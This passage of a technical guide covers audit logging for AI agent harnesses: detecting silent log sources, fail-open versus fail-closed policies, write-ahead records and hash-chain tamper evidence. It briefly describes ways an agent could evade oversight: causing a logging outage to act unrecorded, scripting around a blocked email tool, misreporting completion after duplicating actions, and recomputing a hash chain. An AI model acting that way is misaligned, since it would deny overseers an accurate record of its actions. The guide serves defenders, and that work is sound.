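Late events also occur with push, since a buffer that lasts 83 minutes can deliver events 83 minutes late. So at what point can a reader treat the log for a given hour as finished? Stream processing, the branch of computing that calculates results from events as they arrive, uses watermarks for this. A watermark is an estimate that all events up to a certain time have arrived. A simple version is:

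watermark = time of the newest event received − allowed lateness

If the newest event from the mail system is from 10:29 and the operator allows 30 minutes for late events, the mail system's watermark is 09:59. Each source has its own watermark, and the lowest of them is the watermark for the whole store. If the harness's watermark is 10:25 and the authorization server's is 10:20, the store's is therefore 09:59. If the harness logged an email call at 10:02 and the store has no matching delivery event, the event may just be late, but if the call was at 09:30, the missing event is worth investigating.

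Operators can set the allowed lateness based on past delays. If 99.9% of the events that arrived did so within 45 minutes, a 45-minute limit should miss about one in a thousand. A longer limit would miss fewer, but investigators would have to wait longer before relying on the log.

However, these statistics include only events that arrived. If a full queue dropped a thousand events from 09:55, the measured delays don't change, and the watermark moves past 09:55 as usual. A watermark therefore helps distinguish late events from missing ones only among events that are still on their way.

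A quiet source can hold back the whole store. If the mail system has no events for an hour, for example, the formula leaves its watermark where it was. The software could instead move the watermark forward with the clock, but then a source that has failed would look up to date. Heartbeats, which are messages a source sends even when it has no events, help distinguish a quiet source from a failed one.

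Since completeness depends on the time of reading, a claim that a log is complete should state when the log was read as well as the period the claim covers. For example, a search for emails sent between 10:00 and 10:10 might find 41 at 10:15 and 42 at 10:35. An auditor can repeat and check the claim "42 emails, complete as of 10:35", whereas the count alone could be wrong by the evening.

The central store should therefore record when each event arrived as well as when it happened. An auditor can then reconstruct what the store contained at 10:15. That could settle whether a reviewer overlooked the 42nd email or could not have seen it.

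### Push and pull compared

Push and pull also require different credentials. With push, every source needs permission to write to the collector, and an agent that gains control of its harness could use that permission to send false events. If the permission covers only writing, the agent could not read or delete other sources' events. With pull, the collector has permission to read from every source, so anyone who breaks into it may gain access to the whole organisation's audit data.

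| | Push | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The source crashes, its buffer overflows, or it stops retrying; without acknowledgements, any break in the network can lose events | The outage outlasts the source's retention period, or the collector skips late events |
| Delay | Usually seconds; after an outage, as long as the outage plus the time to clear the backlog | The source's own delay plus the time until the next poll, often minutes and sometimes hours |
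| Credentials | Each source can write to the collector; an expired credential cuts off that source | The collector can read from each source; an expired credential cuts off everything it was used for |
| What silence means | The source had nothing to report, has stopped, or can't reach the collector, and the collector can't tell which | A failed request points to the connection or the credential; a successful but empty reply means that there were no events, that they are late, or that the source has stopped recording them |

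## How can an operator tell that a source has stopped reporting?

The central store looks the same when an agent is idle as when its source has stopped reporting. If the store has received nothing from the firm's document agent for two hours, nobody may have given the agent a task. Or the harness's credential may have expired, and the agent may have been emailing documents since then without any record reaching the store. To tell the two cases apart, the operator has to know what the source should have sent, or make it send something even when the agent is idle.

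Operators who do neither may not notice for a long time. One user, commenting on *Alert if Enabled Syslog Agent stops sending data for an extended period*, a feature request to the security company Huntress, recalls losing about two weeks of logs from a filtering service before anyone noticed.

### An inventory of expected sources

The operator first needs a list of the sources that should be reporting. A query that counts the last two hours' events by source returns rows only for sources with at least one event, so a source that sent nothing in that time is missing from the results. Sultan77, in *Silent Log Source*, asked Splunk's user forum how to find machines that had stopped sending logs. One reply suggested keeping a list of the expected machines, adding each to the results with a count of zero, and showing those whose total is still zero. LuxPL (2022), in *Log sources down*, asked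 a similar question about Microsoft Sentinel, a tool for searching and monitoring logs, and got much the same advice, because no Sentinel query can list all log sources.

Such a list is harder to make for agents than for servers, since any team can start an agent without telling anyone. Identity records are a good place to start. Scalzi (2026) explains in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* that each agent managed through Microsoft's Agent 365 gets a directory identity with owners and sign-in logs. According to Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, some agents built with Copilot Studio, its custom agent builder, can also have their own Microsoft 365 account. If an identity signed in yesterday but the store has no events from it, someone should find out why.

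Identity records leave out agents that work through a person's account, such as a coding agent on an employee's laptop. Microsoft's security software can monitor some of these, but Scalzi lists only four supported products, and the feature was still in beta in November 2026. Microsoft Defender also doesn't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, because Microsoft operates Copilot and records its activity elsewhere. An operator who copied Defender's list would start with an incomplete inventory.

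Billing records can reveal some sources that have stopped reporting, and some agents that nobody registered, because model providers usually charge by use. If a bill broken down by access key shows £300 in charges for one key in March, but the log store has no events for that key, then either an agent was never connected to the store or a source has stopped reporting. Bills won't reveal an agent that runs on the firm's own model or on an employee's personal subscription.

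Deployment records, such as those of the system that starts containers, also give start and stop times. These records are useful for agents that exist for only a few minutes. If the system started 212 containers on Tuesday and the store has events from only 209, the operator knows that events from three containers are missing, even though all 212 containers no longer exist.

Operators should also check the store for types of log that the inventory doesn't list. The set-up in lopes.id's *Log Health Monitoring* raises an alert when an unknown type of log starts arriving, which usually means the inventory is out of date. For each source, the inventory should give the owner, the expected event types and how often they normally occur. A second person should approve removals, because deleting a source from the inventory also turns off its alarm.

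### What each check can catch

With an inventory, the operator can run several checks on each source. None of them is enough alone.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last event | A source that has stopped completely | The loss of some events while others still arrive; the failure of a quiet source, for hours or days |
| Heartbeat | A complete stop, within minutes | Events that the source never creates, or that take a different route from the heartbeat |
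| Delay between event and arrival | A growing backlog | Events that never arrive |
| Volume against a baseline | Large drops and gradual declines | Small losses, rare event types, and losses that began before the baseline |
| Error and drop counters | Events that a collector rejects or a full buffer discards | Events that the source never creates; losses in a crash that also wipes the counter |
| Parse failures and empty fields | Events that arrive but that a search can't find or use | Events that don't arrive |
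| Test events | A failure anywhere on the tested route, for the tested event types | Other event types, intermittent failures, and anything that breaks after the test |

The operator should calculate the time since a source's last event from the store's record of when that event arrived. If the check uses the source's own timestamps, a source whose clock is a day fast will appear to be reporting for a day after it stops. The operator also needs a separate figure for each source. If ten harnesses share one label, events from the nine working ones can hide the failure of the tenth. For its silent-host monitoring, Google Cloud has operators copy each machine's name into a label of its own.

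Error counters matter because senders treat some failures as permanent and don't retry. For example, Datadog's program for sending logs to its monitoring service retries when the service is unavailable, but not when the service returns an error code meaning that the request is malformed, has a missing or invalid credential, lacks permission, or is too large. An expired credential could therefore cause the operator to lose events even though the network and the service both work.

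A full buffer usually leaves a trace as well. When the local store in Dynatrace's monitoring software reaches its limit, 600 MB by default, it rejects new records and writes "Log persistence full, rejecting logs" to its own log. The message helps only if someone has set up an alert for it.

Parse failures happen when the store receives an event but can't split it into fields. Suppose a harness update renames the field "agent" to "agent_id". Every event still arrives, but a search for doc-agent finds no events logged after the update. *How to ensure SIEM health and data quality*, by the security company Expel, recommends tracking the parse failure rate for each source. The operator should also track how often each necessary field is empty, since an event can parse correctly and still lack the file name, as Microsoft's Copilot events did in 2025.

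### How long a silence is suspicious

If events arrive independently of each other at an average rate λ, the probability that a gap lasts longer than t is e^(−λt). An operator who wants only one normal gap in a million to trigger an alarm sets this equal to 0.000001 and solves for t:

t = ln(1,000,000) ÷ λ ≈ 13.8 ÷ λ

A source with 40 events an hour needs a threshold of about 21 minutes. A source with one event every two hours needs about 28 hours, so it could stop reporting more than a day before the alarm goes off.

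A fixed threshold suits few sources. IBM's instructions for QRadar, its log-monitoring product, give a default of 3,600 seconds, or one hour. That threshold would delay the busy source's alarm by 39 minutes for almost no benefit. About 61% of the quiet source's normal gaps last longer than an hour, so its alarm would go off falsely around seven times a day, and people would soon ignore it.

One in a million also sounds rarer than it is, because the busy source has about 350,000 gaps a year. It would raise a false alarm roughly every three years, and 200 such sources would raise about 70 a year between them. It makes more sense to decide how many false alarms a year are acceptable:

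t = ln(events per year ÷ acceptable false alarms per year) ÷ λ

With one false alarm per source every ten years, the thresholds become about 23 minutes and 21 hours.

Agents don't fit this model well, because their events come in bursts. In the firm's case, the harness writes eight events per run. If there are five runs an hour, each lasting a minute or less, the average is 40 events an hour, which gives a threshold of about 21 minutes. About 18% of the gaps between runs are longer than that, so the operator would get nearly one false alarm an hour. Using the rate of runs instead gives a threshold of 13.8 ÷ 5, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes. Even that would cause false alarms at night, when nobody gives the agent any tasks. The operator could set separate thresholds for nights and weekends, or base them on past gaps, but a quiet source produces too few gaps to estimate how long a one-in-a-million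 gap would be.

Heartbeats avoid the problem. Suppose the harness sends one every minute and the network loses 1% of them at random. The probability of losing three in a row is 0.01³, again one in a million. The operator can raise an alarm after three or four minutes without a heartbeat, whether the agent acts 40 times an hour or once a month. In practice, a short network fault can block several heartbeats in a row, so five minutes may be a better choice.

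A heartbeat can also include the last sequence number the harness used, which lets the store detect a loss at the end of a run. For example, if the heartbeat at 10:05 gives the number 7 and the store has only events 1 to 5, events 6 and 7 are late or lost. Without the heartbeat, the store could not detect the gap until event 8 arrived. Stellar Cyber's *ATH Example*, the documentation of another security product, describes an alert for heartbeats that report no records received from a log source. Such a heartbeat shows that the sensor works but the source behind it has stopped sending records.

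Expel calls heartbeats the most reliable way to detect silent failures because they test the whole data path. But a heartbeat tests only the part of the path it shares with events, so the harness should put heartbeats in the same queue as its events and send both with the same credential.

### Microsoft's log loss of September 2024

In September 2024, Microsoft lost part of the security logs of some of its cloud customers because one component of a program failed while the others kept working. The fault began at around 23:00 UTC on 2 September, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Microsoft's review, which Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* quotes, describes roughly this sequence:

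1. Microsoft changed its log-collection service to fix a limit in it.
2. The change triggered a deadlock in some copies of a monitoring program that runs on Microsoft's servers. The parts of the program that upload events gradually got stuck waiting for each other.
3. The rest of the program kept collecting events and saving them in a local cache.
4. Where the cache filled up, the program overwrote the oldest events.
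5. Restarting the program freed the uploads and sent whatever the cache still held.

Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September, and by 19 September it had a partial workaround of periodically restarting the programs or their servers. Mitiga, a security company, reports that sign-in logs from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, may have been incomplete from 5 September to 3 October, and Azure Virtual Desktop logs from 14 to 29 September. The losses started between three and twelve days after the fault, probably because the uploads froze gradually and the caches took time to fill. An alarm on the age of the oldest unsent event might have given Microsoft time to restart the programs before their caches overflowed.

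A heartbeat would have revealed the failure only if it had gone through the frozen uploader. If the working part of the program had sent it over a separate connection, it would have kept arriving while the uploader was frozen. The measure of unsent events does need a separate connection, because a stuck uploader can't send a report of its own backlog.

Customers had few ways to find out for themselves that data was missing. Their services kept running, and Microsoft acknowledged that alerts based on the missing data might not have worked. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had rolled back the change and informed all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of two that had heard nothing. The notice was also easy to miss. According to cloudscout.one's *Multiple Services* (2024), only a global administrator or a designated privacy reader could open it,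 and the person in charge of the audit log may have neither role.

Mitiga reports that Microsoft undercharged for a software-signing service because entries from it were missing. An operator who uses bills to find sources that have stopped reporting should therefore check that the bills aren't calculated from the same event records as the log.

Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* reports that Microsoft responded by promising to monitor the health of its log collection, close gaps in its end-to-end tests, and manage the logs of critical services centrally.

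### Partial failures

Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) describes a later gap elsewhere in Microsoft's systems. On 17 February 2025, a code change stopped some Entra sign-in events from reaching Defender for Cloud Apps, a product that looks for suspicious activity. Microsoft deployed a fix nine months later, on 30 November 2025, and told customers on 16 March 2026. Other events kept arriving, so a check for complete silence would not have detected the gap. The missing events were still in Entra's own log, so a customer could have noticed the gap by comparing daily counts in Entra and Defender.

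Volume checks can find partial failures, but small ones take a long time to detect. Suppose an update stops email events, which make up 2% of the 960 events a harness sends each day. The daily total falls by about 19, but if events arrive independently, it normally varies by about √960, or 31, so the operator can't reliably detect the loss from one day's count. For a loss of a share f to exceed three times the normal variation, the operator has to count about 9 ÷ f² events. With f = 0.02, that is 22,500 events, or 23 days. If the events come in groups of eight, the total varies more and detection takes about six months.

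Counting email events separately works much better. At 19 emails a day, a gap reaches the one-in-a-million threshold after about 17 hours, if the emails are independent and spread over the whole day. Baselines should therefore cover each event type as well as the whole source.

Ratios between event types are also useful, because they depend less on how busy the agent is. Every run should have a start event and an end event. If the store has 50 starts and 43 ends, seven runs either crashed, are still going, or have lost their end event.

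If the software keeps updating its baseline, it can come to treat missing events as normal. If a source loses another 1% of its events every week, each week looks almost like the one before. Office 365 for IT Pros warns that nine months of incomplete sign-ins could have distorted Defender's baselines in this way, and that the return of the missing events could then cause false alarms. It seems wise to also keep a fixed baseline, such as the counts from a month in which the operator tested every event type.

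Google Cloud notes that volume alerts with low thresholds detect collector outages, while those with higher thresholds detect gaps further upstream. If a collector normally receives 1,000 events an hour, an alert that fires below 10 detects the collector's failure, but one that fires below 900 could also detect the loss of a single large source that feeds it.

### Test events and the Copilot Studio gaps

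Some important events happen too rarely to establish a baseline. A firm may make only two changes a year to who can use its agent, so a month without such an event is normal. To know whether the log would record a change, the operator has to make one and check.

*Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) describes a test for the logs of Microsoft's AI assistants. A test user sends a harmless prompt containing a unique marker and notes the time. The tester waits at least a day, as Microsoft advises, then looks for the record. The record may arrive without the text of the prompt, because some applications need a separate setting to capture it. The text may also be in the log but hidden from an account that lacks permission to read it. So the tester should compare the record's fields with what was sent, using the same account an investigator would use.

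In August 2025, Datadog's security researchers found a larger gap with the same approach. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that they created a new agent and performed several administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation said it would log. After 30 minutes, only two Copilot Studio events had appeared, and no more followed within 24 hours. Four types of event were missing: changes to an agent's authentication, changes to its conversation logging, sharing it with other users, and publishing a new version. An investigator can use these events to learn who had access to an agent and whether its conversations were being logged.

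Microsoft's response took several months:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | Datadog reports the gaps |
| 15 September | Microsoft confirms that it can reproduce them |
| 23 September | Microsoft rates the problem "Important" |
| 15 October | Datadog confirms that all four event types now appear |
| 13 November | Datadog reports that two of them are missing again |
| 16 December | Microsoft says that another fix is in development |
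| 16 January 2026 | Datadog finds that one of the two appears sometimes |
| 2 March | Microsoft says that its engineers can't reproduce the problem |

When Knowles published the account on 10 March 2026, the events for authentication and conversation logging were still unreliable. The article had not been updated as of 9 September 2026.

Heartbeats and error counters would probably have missed this gap, because the rest of the log worked and the missing events may never have been created. A single round of tests in October would also have given the wrong impression, since two of the event types failed again within a month. Operators should therefore repeat the tests on a schedule and after every update to the harness or the vendor's product. If they test daily and each result takes a day, they may not discover a failure until two days after it starts.

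Intermittent failures take more tests to detect. If the log records an event type only half the time, three tests in a row will still all succeed one time in eight. An operator needs a series of tests, rather than one success, to put a statistical limit on the share of events lost.

Inserting an artificial entry into the harness's queue tests the path from there to the store, but not whether the harness records real emails. It is better to have the agent send a test email to an address the firm owns. Since the model may make a different tool call each time, the tester should check that the email arrived before looking for the event in the log. Otherwise, a test in which the agent never sent anything would look like a gap in the log. The event also needs a marker so that investigators can exclude it, but filters and collectors should treat it like any other event, or the test will provide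 little evidence about whether ordinary events are recorded.

### When the monitor fails

The program that runs these checks can also fail without warning. If no alarm goes off, either every source is working or the checks have stopped. Some monitors can't raise the right alarm even when they run normally. *Silent Log Source Detection*, a post by a user of the monitoring product LogicMonitor, describes a measure of log usage that updates only when logs arrive. A "no data" alert based on that measure would never go off, so the user wrote a separate check that fetches the figures at regular intervals.

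WatchGuard monitors customers' systems for attacks. According to its *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026), a background task that delivered data from Microsoft 365 did not run correctly for 56 and a half hours, from 15:00 UTC on 24 January until engineers fixed it at 23:30 UTC on 26 January. This affected some of WatchGuard's detections, but Microsoft 365's built-in alerts continued to work, so customers who received them directly still had some protection.

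Repairs can depend on the component that failed. In May 2025, ThousandEyes, which makes network-monitoring software, found that two Windows versions of its monitoring program lacked some necessary components. According to ThousandEyes' *Endpoint Agent version 1.240.1 and 1.240.2 Windows x64 failed to run* (2025), automatic updates to these versions stopped both the program and its updater from running. Later releases therefore couldn't fix the problem automatically, and customers had to manually install either a new version or the missing components.

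A monitor therefore needs an outside check. Usually, the monitor sends a message every few minutes to a separate service, which alerts a person when the messages stop. The monitor should send each message only after it has successfully queried the central store and gone through the inventory, because otherwise the messages could continue while its checks fail. The separate service should run on another provider's machines, with its own credentials. It should also have its own way of reaching people, because if both send alerts through the firm's mail system, a mail outage blocks the alerts from both.

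The operator should also test whether the alarm reaches someone. Once a month, they can disconnect a test source without telling the person on duty and time the response. This covers problems that automatic checks miss, such as an alert that goes to an employee who has left the firm.

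## Should an agent act when its actions cannot be recorded?

When a log fails, an agent's harness can let it keep acting without a record ("fail-open") or block its actions until they can be recorded again ("fail-closed"). Every harness has some policy, even if nobody chose one, because the code that writes an event has to do something when the write fails. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a set of experiments on interrupted tool calls, recommends making the choice explicit.

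The main argument for blocking is that someone may cause an outage deliberately. If agents keep working while the log is down, anyone who can fill a disk or cut a connection can get them to act without leaving a record. The agent itself may be able to do this if it can write to its own machine. Blocking also lets an investigator draw a conclusion from a missing event. If the harness never acts without recording, and nobody has deleted any records, the absence of an email event means the harness didn't send an email.

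The main argument for letting an agent act without a record is that the action can be worth more than the record. Suppose an attack overloads the log while a security agent is trying to close a stolen account. A harness that blocks unrecorded actions would leave the account open. Blocking also gives attackers a new target, since stopping the log would stop every agent. It can also cause irreversible harm, such as a missed court deadline, while the firm may be able to recover a missing record from the mail system.

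### Recording before acting

Blocking works only if the harness learns that the log has failed before it acts. For the approved email, it would go through these steps:

1. The harness writes an intention: doc-agent is about to send the summary to counsel@lawfirm.example, with the identifier tx-19.
2. It waits for confirmation that the log has stored the intention. If none arrives, it doesn't send the email.
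3. It calls the email tool.
4. It writes the outcome, such as "accepted by the mail gateway", and waits for confirmation before it passes the result to the model.

This order comes from databases. *LogAct* (2026), a proposal for building agents around a shared log, explains that a database writes a description of each transaction to a log before changing its data. After a crash, the database can use the log to finish or undo the transaction. Agents' actions are too varied for that, and many have no predefined way to undo them, but a harness can still use the log to identify which actions a crash interrupted.

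What "stored" means depends on the harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes one that hands each record to the operating system before a tool with side effects starts. The record survives if the harness crashes, but a power cut can destroy it. Forcing each record onto the disk protects against both, but takes longer. Neither method helps if someone deletes the container and its disk, so for serious actions another machine should store the record and confirm that it has done so.

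A crash can happen at any point in the four steps:

| When the harness crashes | What the log holds | What happened to the email |
|---|---|---|
| Before the log stores the intention | nothing | not sent |
| After the log stores the intention, before the email call | intention | not sent |
| During the call, before a reply arrives | intention | sent, not sent, or still on its way |
| After the reply, before the log stores the outcome | intention | sent or refused |
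| After the log stores the outcome | intention and outcome | as the outcome states |

The three middle rows look identical in the log. A harness that recorded only after acting would log nothing in those cases, even if the email had gone out. Recording the intention first gives an investigator an uncertain entry to follow up instead of no entry. But the log may then contain entries for emails that were never sent, so a reader shouldn't count intentions as actions.

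Joshi's harness marks such a call "outcome unknown, check before repeating", and some other harnesses refuse to continue until a person has dealt with it. After a crash, Joshi's harness gives that label even to calls that never started. Writing an extra record just before each call would narrow the uncertainty, but the harness could still crash between that record and the call.

### Why some outcomes stay unknown

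The log and the mail system are separate programs, and each can save only its own changes, so a crash can happen after either one saves but before the other does. If the action changes the same database that holds the log, a single transaction can save both the change and its log entry. Separate systems can also save their changes together if each prepares its change and waits for a shared decision to save or cancel, but an outside mail service would have to support that procedure, and few do.

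*L3M* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, stores its records before anything they authorize leaves the process. It still treats an action and the record of its result as separate operations, so a crash between them requires a check or a safe retry.

A retry is safe if the request is idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. The harness usually attaches a key to the request, such as the intention's identifier. If the service has already handled a request with that key, it returns the original result without repeating the action. The retry establishes the current state, but it may not show an investigator when the action happened, because the retry itself could have caused it. The harness should check that the permission is still valid before retrying, and record the retry as a new attempt under the same intention.

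The alternative is to query the outside system, for example by searching the Sent folder for the email. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this can't always work. Suppose the email call times out, and the harness searches for ten minutes, finds nothing and sends the email again. If the original request takes thirteen minutes and the Sent folder lags by two, the search ends before the first email appears, and the recipient gets two emails. A longer wait helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, which few do.

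Li tested whether agents duplicate requests after a fault, using six simulated services and agents based on nine models. When a service had carried out the request and only the reply was lost, the strongest models caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, they caused duplicates in 56% of runs. In a separate comparison across all the models and faults, letting every write accept a key that identifies repeated requests reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The outcome record should therefore come from the service's reply, not from the model's account.

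Email is a hard case in Li's simulation because the mail service accepts no key and nobody can recall a sent message. If a search finds nothing, the harness may have to leave the outcome unknown and ask a person.

When a service supports both keys and queries, recovery can work well. Xu crashed a runtime 100 times, each time after an action but before the runtime recorded that the action was complete. With queries off, the runtime caused no duplicates but left all 100 outcomes unknown, while with queries on it left none unknown. The results were the same on Windows and Linux, but Xu also built the system that the agent acted on, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

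Xu also made evidence writes fail. The runtime writes evidence after each action and won't mark the action complete without it, so 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. An operator who blocks actions that can't be recorded will also see unresolved actions whenever the log fails after recording the intention but before recording the outcome.

### What each policy costs

A logging path that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If a fleet of agents attempts 1,000 actions an hour, about 8,800 actions a year will be either blocked or unrecorded, depending on whether agents stop when logging is down. The real number may be higher, because logs often fail when agents are busiest.

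The length of each outage matters more if the agent blocks than if it carries on. If the 8.8 hours consist of 526 one-minute outages, blocking delays each affected action by half a minute on average, and few people would notice. If they are a single outage, blocking holds up work for a full working day. Carrying on without a buffer loses the same number of records in both cases, but a large enough buffer on disk can save most of them if the disk survives.

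An operator can compare the costs for each type of action. Blocking is cheaper if:

probability that someone will need the record × loss if it is missing > cost of delaying the action

Suppose one payment in 10,000 leads to a dispute, and the firm loses £50,000 if it has no record of the payment. The expected loss is £5 per unrecorded payment, so if a delay costs £2, the agent should wait until it can record the payment. If a routine file read is equally likely to lead to a dispute but the possible loss is £500, the expected loss is 5p, and the agent should carry on. The calculation assumes that logging outages are unrelated to disputes. If somebody causes an outage to hide a payment, a dispute is far more likely.

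Recording also takes time when nothing fails. On Linux, Xu's full runtime handled 42 actions a second, compared with 319 for the version without safeguards. On Windows, it handled 3, compared with about 21. Logging accounts for only part of the difference, because the full runtime also handles permissions, keys and recovery. Even 3 actions a second is 10,800 an hour, so delays to individual actions would probably be noticeable in the fleet above before it ran out of capacity.

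### The choice in Linux and in NIST's controls

The Linux audit system, which records what programs do on a machine, lets administrators choose a response to failure. Its manual page *auditctl(8)* gives three settings for errors in the kernel, the core of the operating system:

| Setting | Response when the kernel can't deliver a record |
|---|---|
| 0, silent | Carry on and report nothing |
| 1, printk (default) | Carry on and write to the kernel's own message log |
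| 2, panic | Stop the whole machine |

The manual suggests that secure environments will probably want to use a failure setting of 2. Grubb writes in *audit_set_failure(3)* that the purpose is to prevent anyone from using the machine once it has lost audit events.

When the kernel is overloaded, it waits before resorting to these responses. Its queue holds 64 records by default, and when the queue is full, the kernel waits up to 60 seconds for space. A short overload therefore slows programs down without losing records.

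The kernel also counts the records it has discarded because the queue overflowed. Administrators who keep the system running can estimate how much is missing, which most agent harnesses don't let them do. A single action can produce several records, so the counter doesn't give the number of actions. Administrators can reset the counter to zero, so the central store should keep regular copies of its value.

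Even the strictest setting leaves gaps. The usual rules write a record when a program's request to the kernel finishes, so a panic comes too late to prevent the unrecorded action. In a mailing-list reply, *What constitutes -f failure?*, Grubb (2013) explained that the setting also covers only the kernel. A separate configuration file controls the program that writes records to disk, so an administrator who changes only the kernel setting may find that the machine keeps running with a full audit disk.

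Many organisations follow *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), also known as SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control AU-5 covers failures of audit logging. As csf.tools' *AU-5* reproduces it, when logging fails an organisation must alert specified people within a period it sets, then take any additional actions it has defined, such as shutting the system down or overwriting the oldest records. NIST's discussion of the control, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, also allows an organisation to do nothing beyond the alert, so it can comply whether it shuts the system down or lets it keep running.

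An optional addition, AU-5(4), goes further. According to myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure*, when logging fails, the organisation chooses between a full shutdown, a partial shutdown and a mode with limited functions, unless it has another way to log. NIST does not include this addition in its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, and it acknowledges in the guidance that keeping essential work going may matter more than a complete shutdown. In the limited mode, an agent could be allowed to read and draft but not send or delete.

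### A log that loses records under load

A harness can block an unrecorded action only if it can detect that the write to the log has failed. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a log that lost records without warning. In its design, a planner drafts an agent's actions, a policy gate approves or refuses them, an executor carries them out, and an auditor reviews the records. Decisions, executions and receipts go into one file, the ledger. The ledger was complete when the tests ran one after another.

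Jing then had several writers add records to the ledger at the same time:

| Simultaneous writers | Records lost before the fix | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0 |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0 |

The test also left 12 torn lines, which the software silently skipped when reading the ledger. To fix this, Jing made each writer lock the file, add its record in a single operation and force it onto the disk. No records were lost in five repetitions at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The lock probably stopped the losses, while forcing records onto the disk mainly protects against power cuts. All the tests ran on one Windows machine, so they don't show how the fix would perform across a network.

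Before the fix, a harness that blocked only on errors would have continued, because there were no errors. It is safer to let only one program control the log and have it confirm each record only after storing it. *L3M* similarly allows only one writer per log.

Blocking also makes the agent wait for the log, and Jing found that this wait can grow as the ledger gets longer. The executor looks up each approval in the ledger before acting. With 50,000 lines, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds because the software read the whole file. A ledger reaches that length in about half a day at 1,000 actions an hour and four records per action. Reading from the end cut the lookup to 0.83 milliseconds.

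Jing's benchmark also included deliberate faults, such as a ledger that the software couldn't write to and a missing policy file. The system refused to act in 87.5% of these cases. At one point the measured rate fell to 81.2% because a change to the software had stopped one of the simulated faults from taking effect. An operator who tests blocking should therefore check both that the log was unwritable and that no email arrived.

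### A policy graded by reversibility

Since the cost of a missing record varies so much between actions, a single policy for all of them seems too crude. An operator could instead decide by how easily someone can reverse the action:

| Action | Example | While the central store is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Save a draft | Carry on, and keep the events in a local buffer |
| Reversible with effort | Edit a shared file | Carry on for a limited time, if the local disk has confirmed the intention and the old version |
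| Irreversible | Send an email, make a payment, read a confidential file into a conversation with outsiders | Block until a machine outside the agent's control confirms the intention |
| Urgent and protective | Close a stolen account | Carry on, alert a named person, and write to a second log |

If 5% of the fleet's actions are irreversible, this policy blocks about 440 actions a year instead of 8,800. The other 8,300 or so proceed, and the operator loses the records of them only if the local copies also fail.

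One objection is that an action may be reversible only if someone knows about it. If an agent changes 300 entries in a customer database and the record disappears, nobody knows which entries to restore. The second row therefore requires the old version as well as the intention. The time limit matters too, because many small changes can be as hard to undo as one large one.

A harness often can't tell whether an action is reversible. A shell command may list a folder or run a script that sends forty emails. Treating every unfamiliar command as irreversible is safest, but it would stop most coding agents whenever the log was down. An operator could let them continue in an isolated copy of the project with no network access, where mistakes are easier to undo.

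Agents may also work around a block. If the email tool returns an error, the agent may write a script that contacts the mail server directly. The block therefore has to cover every route to the action, for instance by being enforced at a gateway, and the error message should include an instruction to wait.

People also work around blocks. A team that loses a day's work to a logging outage may turn the check off and forget to turn it back on. A documented override that expires after an hour and alerts a second person is probably better than a rule that staff learn to get around.

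When the log recovers, the harness should recheck each blocked action before running it, because after eight hours a permission may have expired, or an employee may have sent the email by hand. The harness should also record the actions it drops, so that an investigator can see why an approved email never went out.

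## Does a signed, tamper-evident log prove that nothing is missing?

No, a signed, tamper-evident log can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. Even if a harness records every action before carrying it out, someone may alter or delete the records later. Cryptographic methods can expose such changes, which is why people call these logs tamper-evident, but they can't stop anyone from deleting a record. How much they expose depends on the method and on who holds the keys and the copies of the log.

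### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry carries a hash that the writer computes from the entry's own event and the previous entry's hash:

h_i = H(event_i, h_(i−1))

Real hash functions, such as SHA-256, produce very long numbers, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. A toy function works the same way with small numbers. In this example, four events from a run of the document agent each have a number. To calculate each event's hash, the toy function multiplies the previous hash by ten, adds the event's number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 0.

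| Entry | Event | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The run starts | 11 | 11 + 10 × 0 = 11 | 11 |
| 2 | The agent opens a document | 42 | 42 + 10 × 11 = 152 | 55 |
| 3 | The agent emails it to a press address | 65 | 65 + 10 × 55 = 615 | 33 |
| 4 | The run ends | 30 | 30 + 10 × 33 = 360 | 69 |

If someone changes the recipient in entry 3, so that its number becomes 66, an auditor who recalculates the hash gets 34 but finds 33 in the log. If someone removes entry 3, the auditor gets 95 for the final entry (30 + 10 × 55 = 580) but finds 69. Swapping two entries also causes a mismatch.

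Cutting entries from the end of the log doesn't break the hash chain. Entries 1 and 2, with the hashes 11 and 55, still form a valid chain, so the run seems to have stopped after entry 2.

A plain chain also fails against anyone who knows how it works, because the hash function is public. Someone who removes the email can replace 69 with 95, and the three remaining entries then pass every check. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026), a paper on agents that test computer systems for security holes, therefore distinguishes a person who edits a few records from one who recomputes the whole chain. The paper's harness passed its tests for altered, removed and reordered records. However, the outside copies that would expose a recomputed chain had been designed but not built, so the paper rates the harness's log as only partly tamper-evident.

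### Keys and signatures

The writer can prevent outsiders from recomputing the chain by including a secret key K in each calculation:

h_i = HMAC(K, event_i, h_(i−1))

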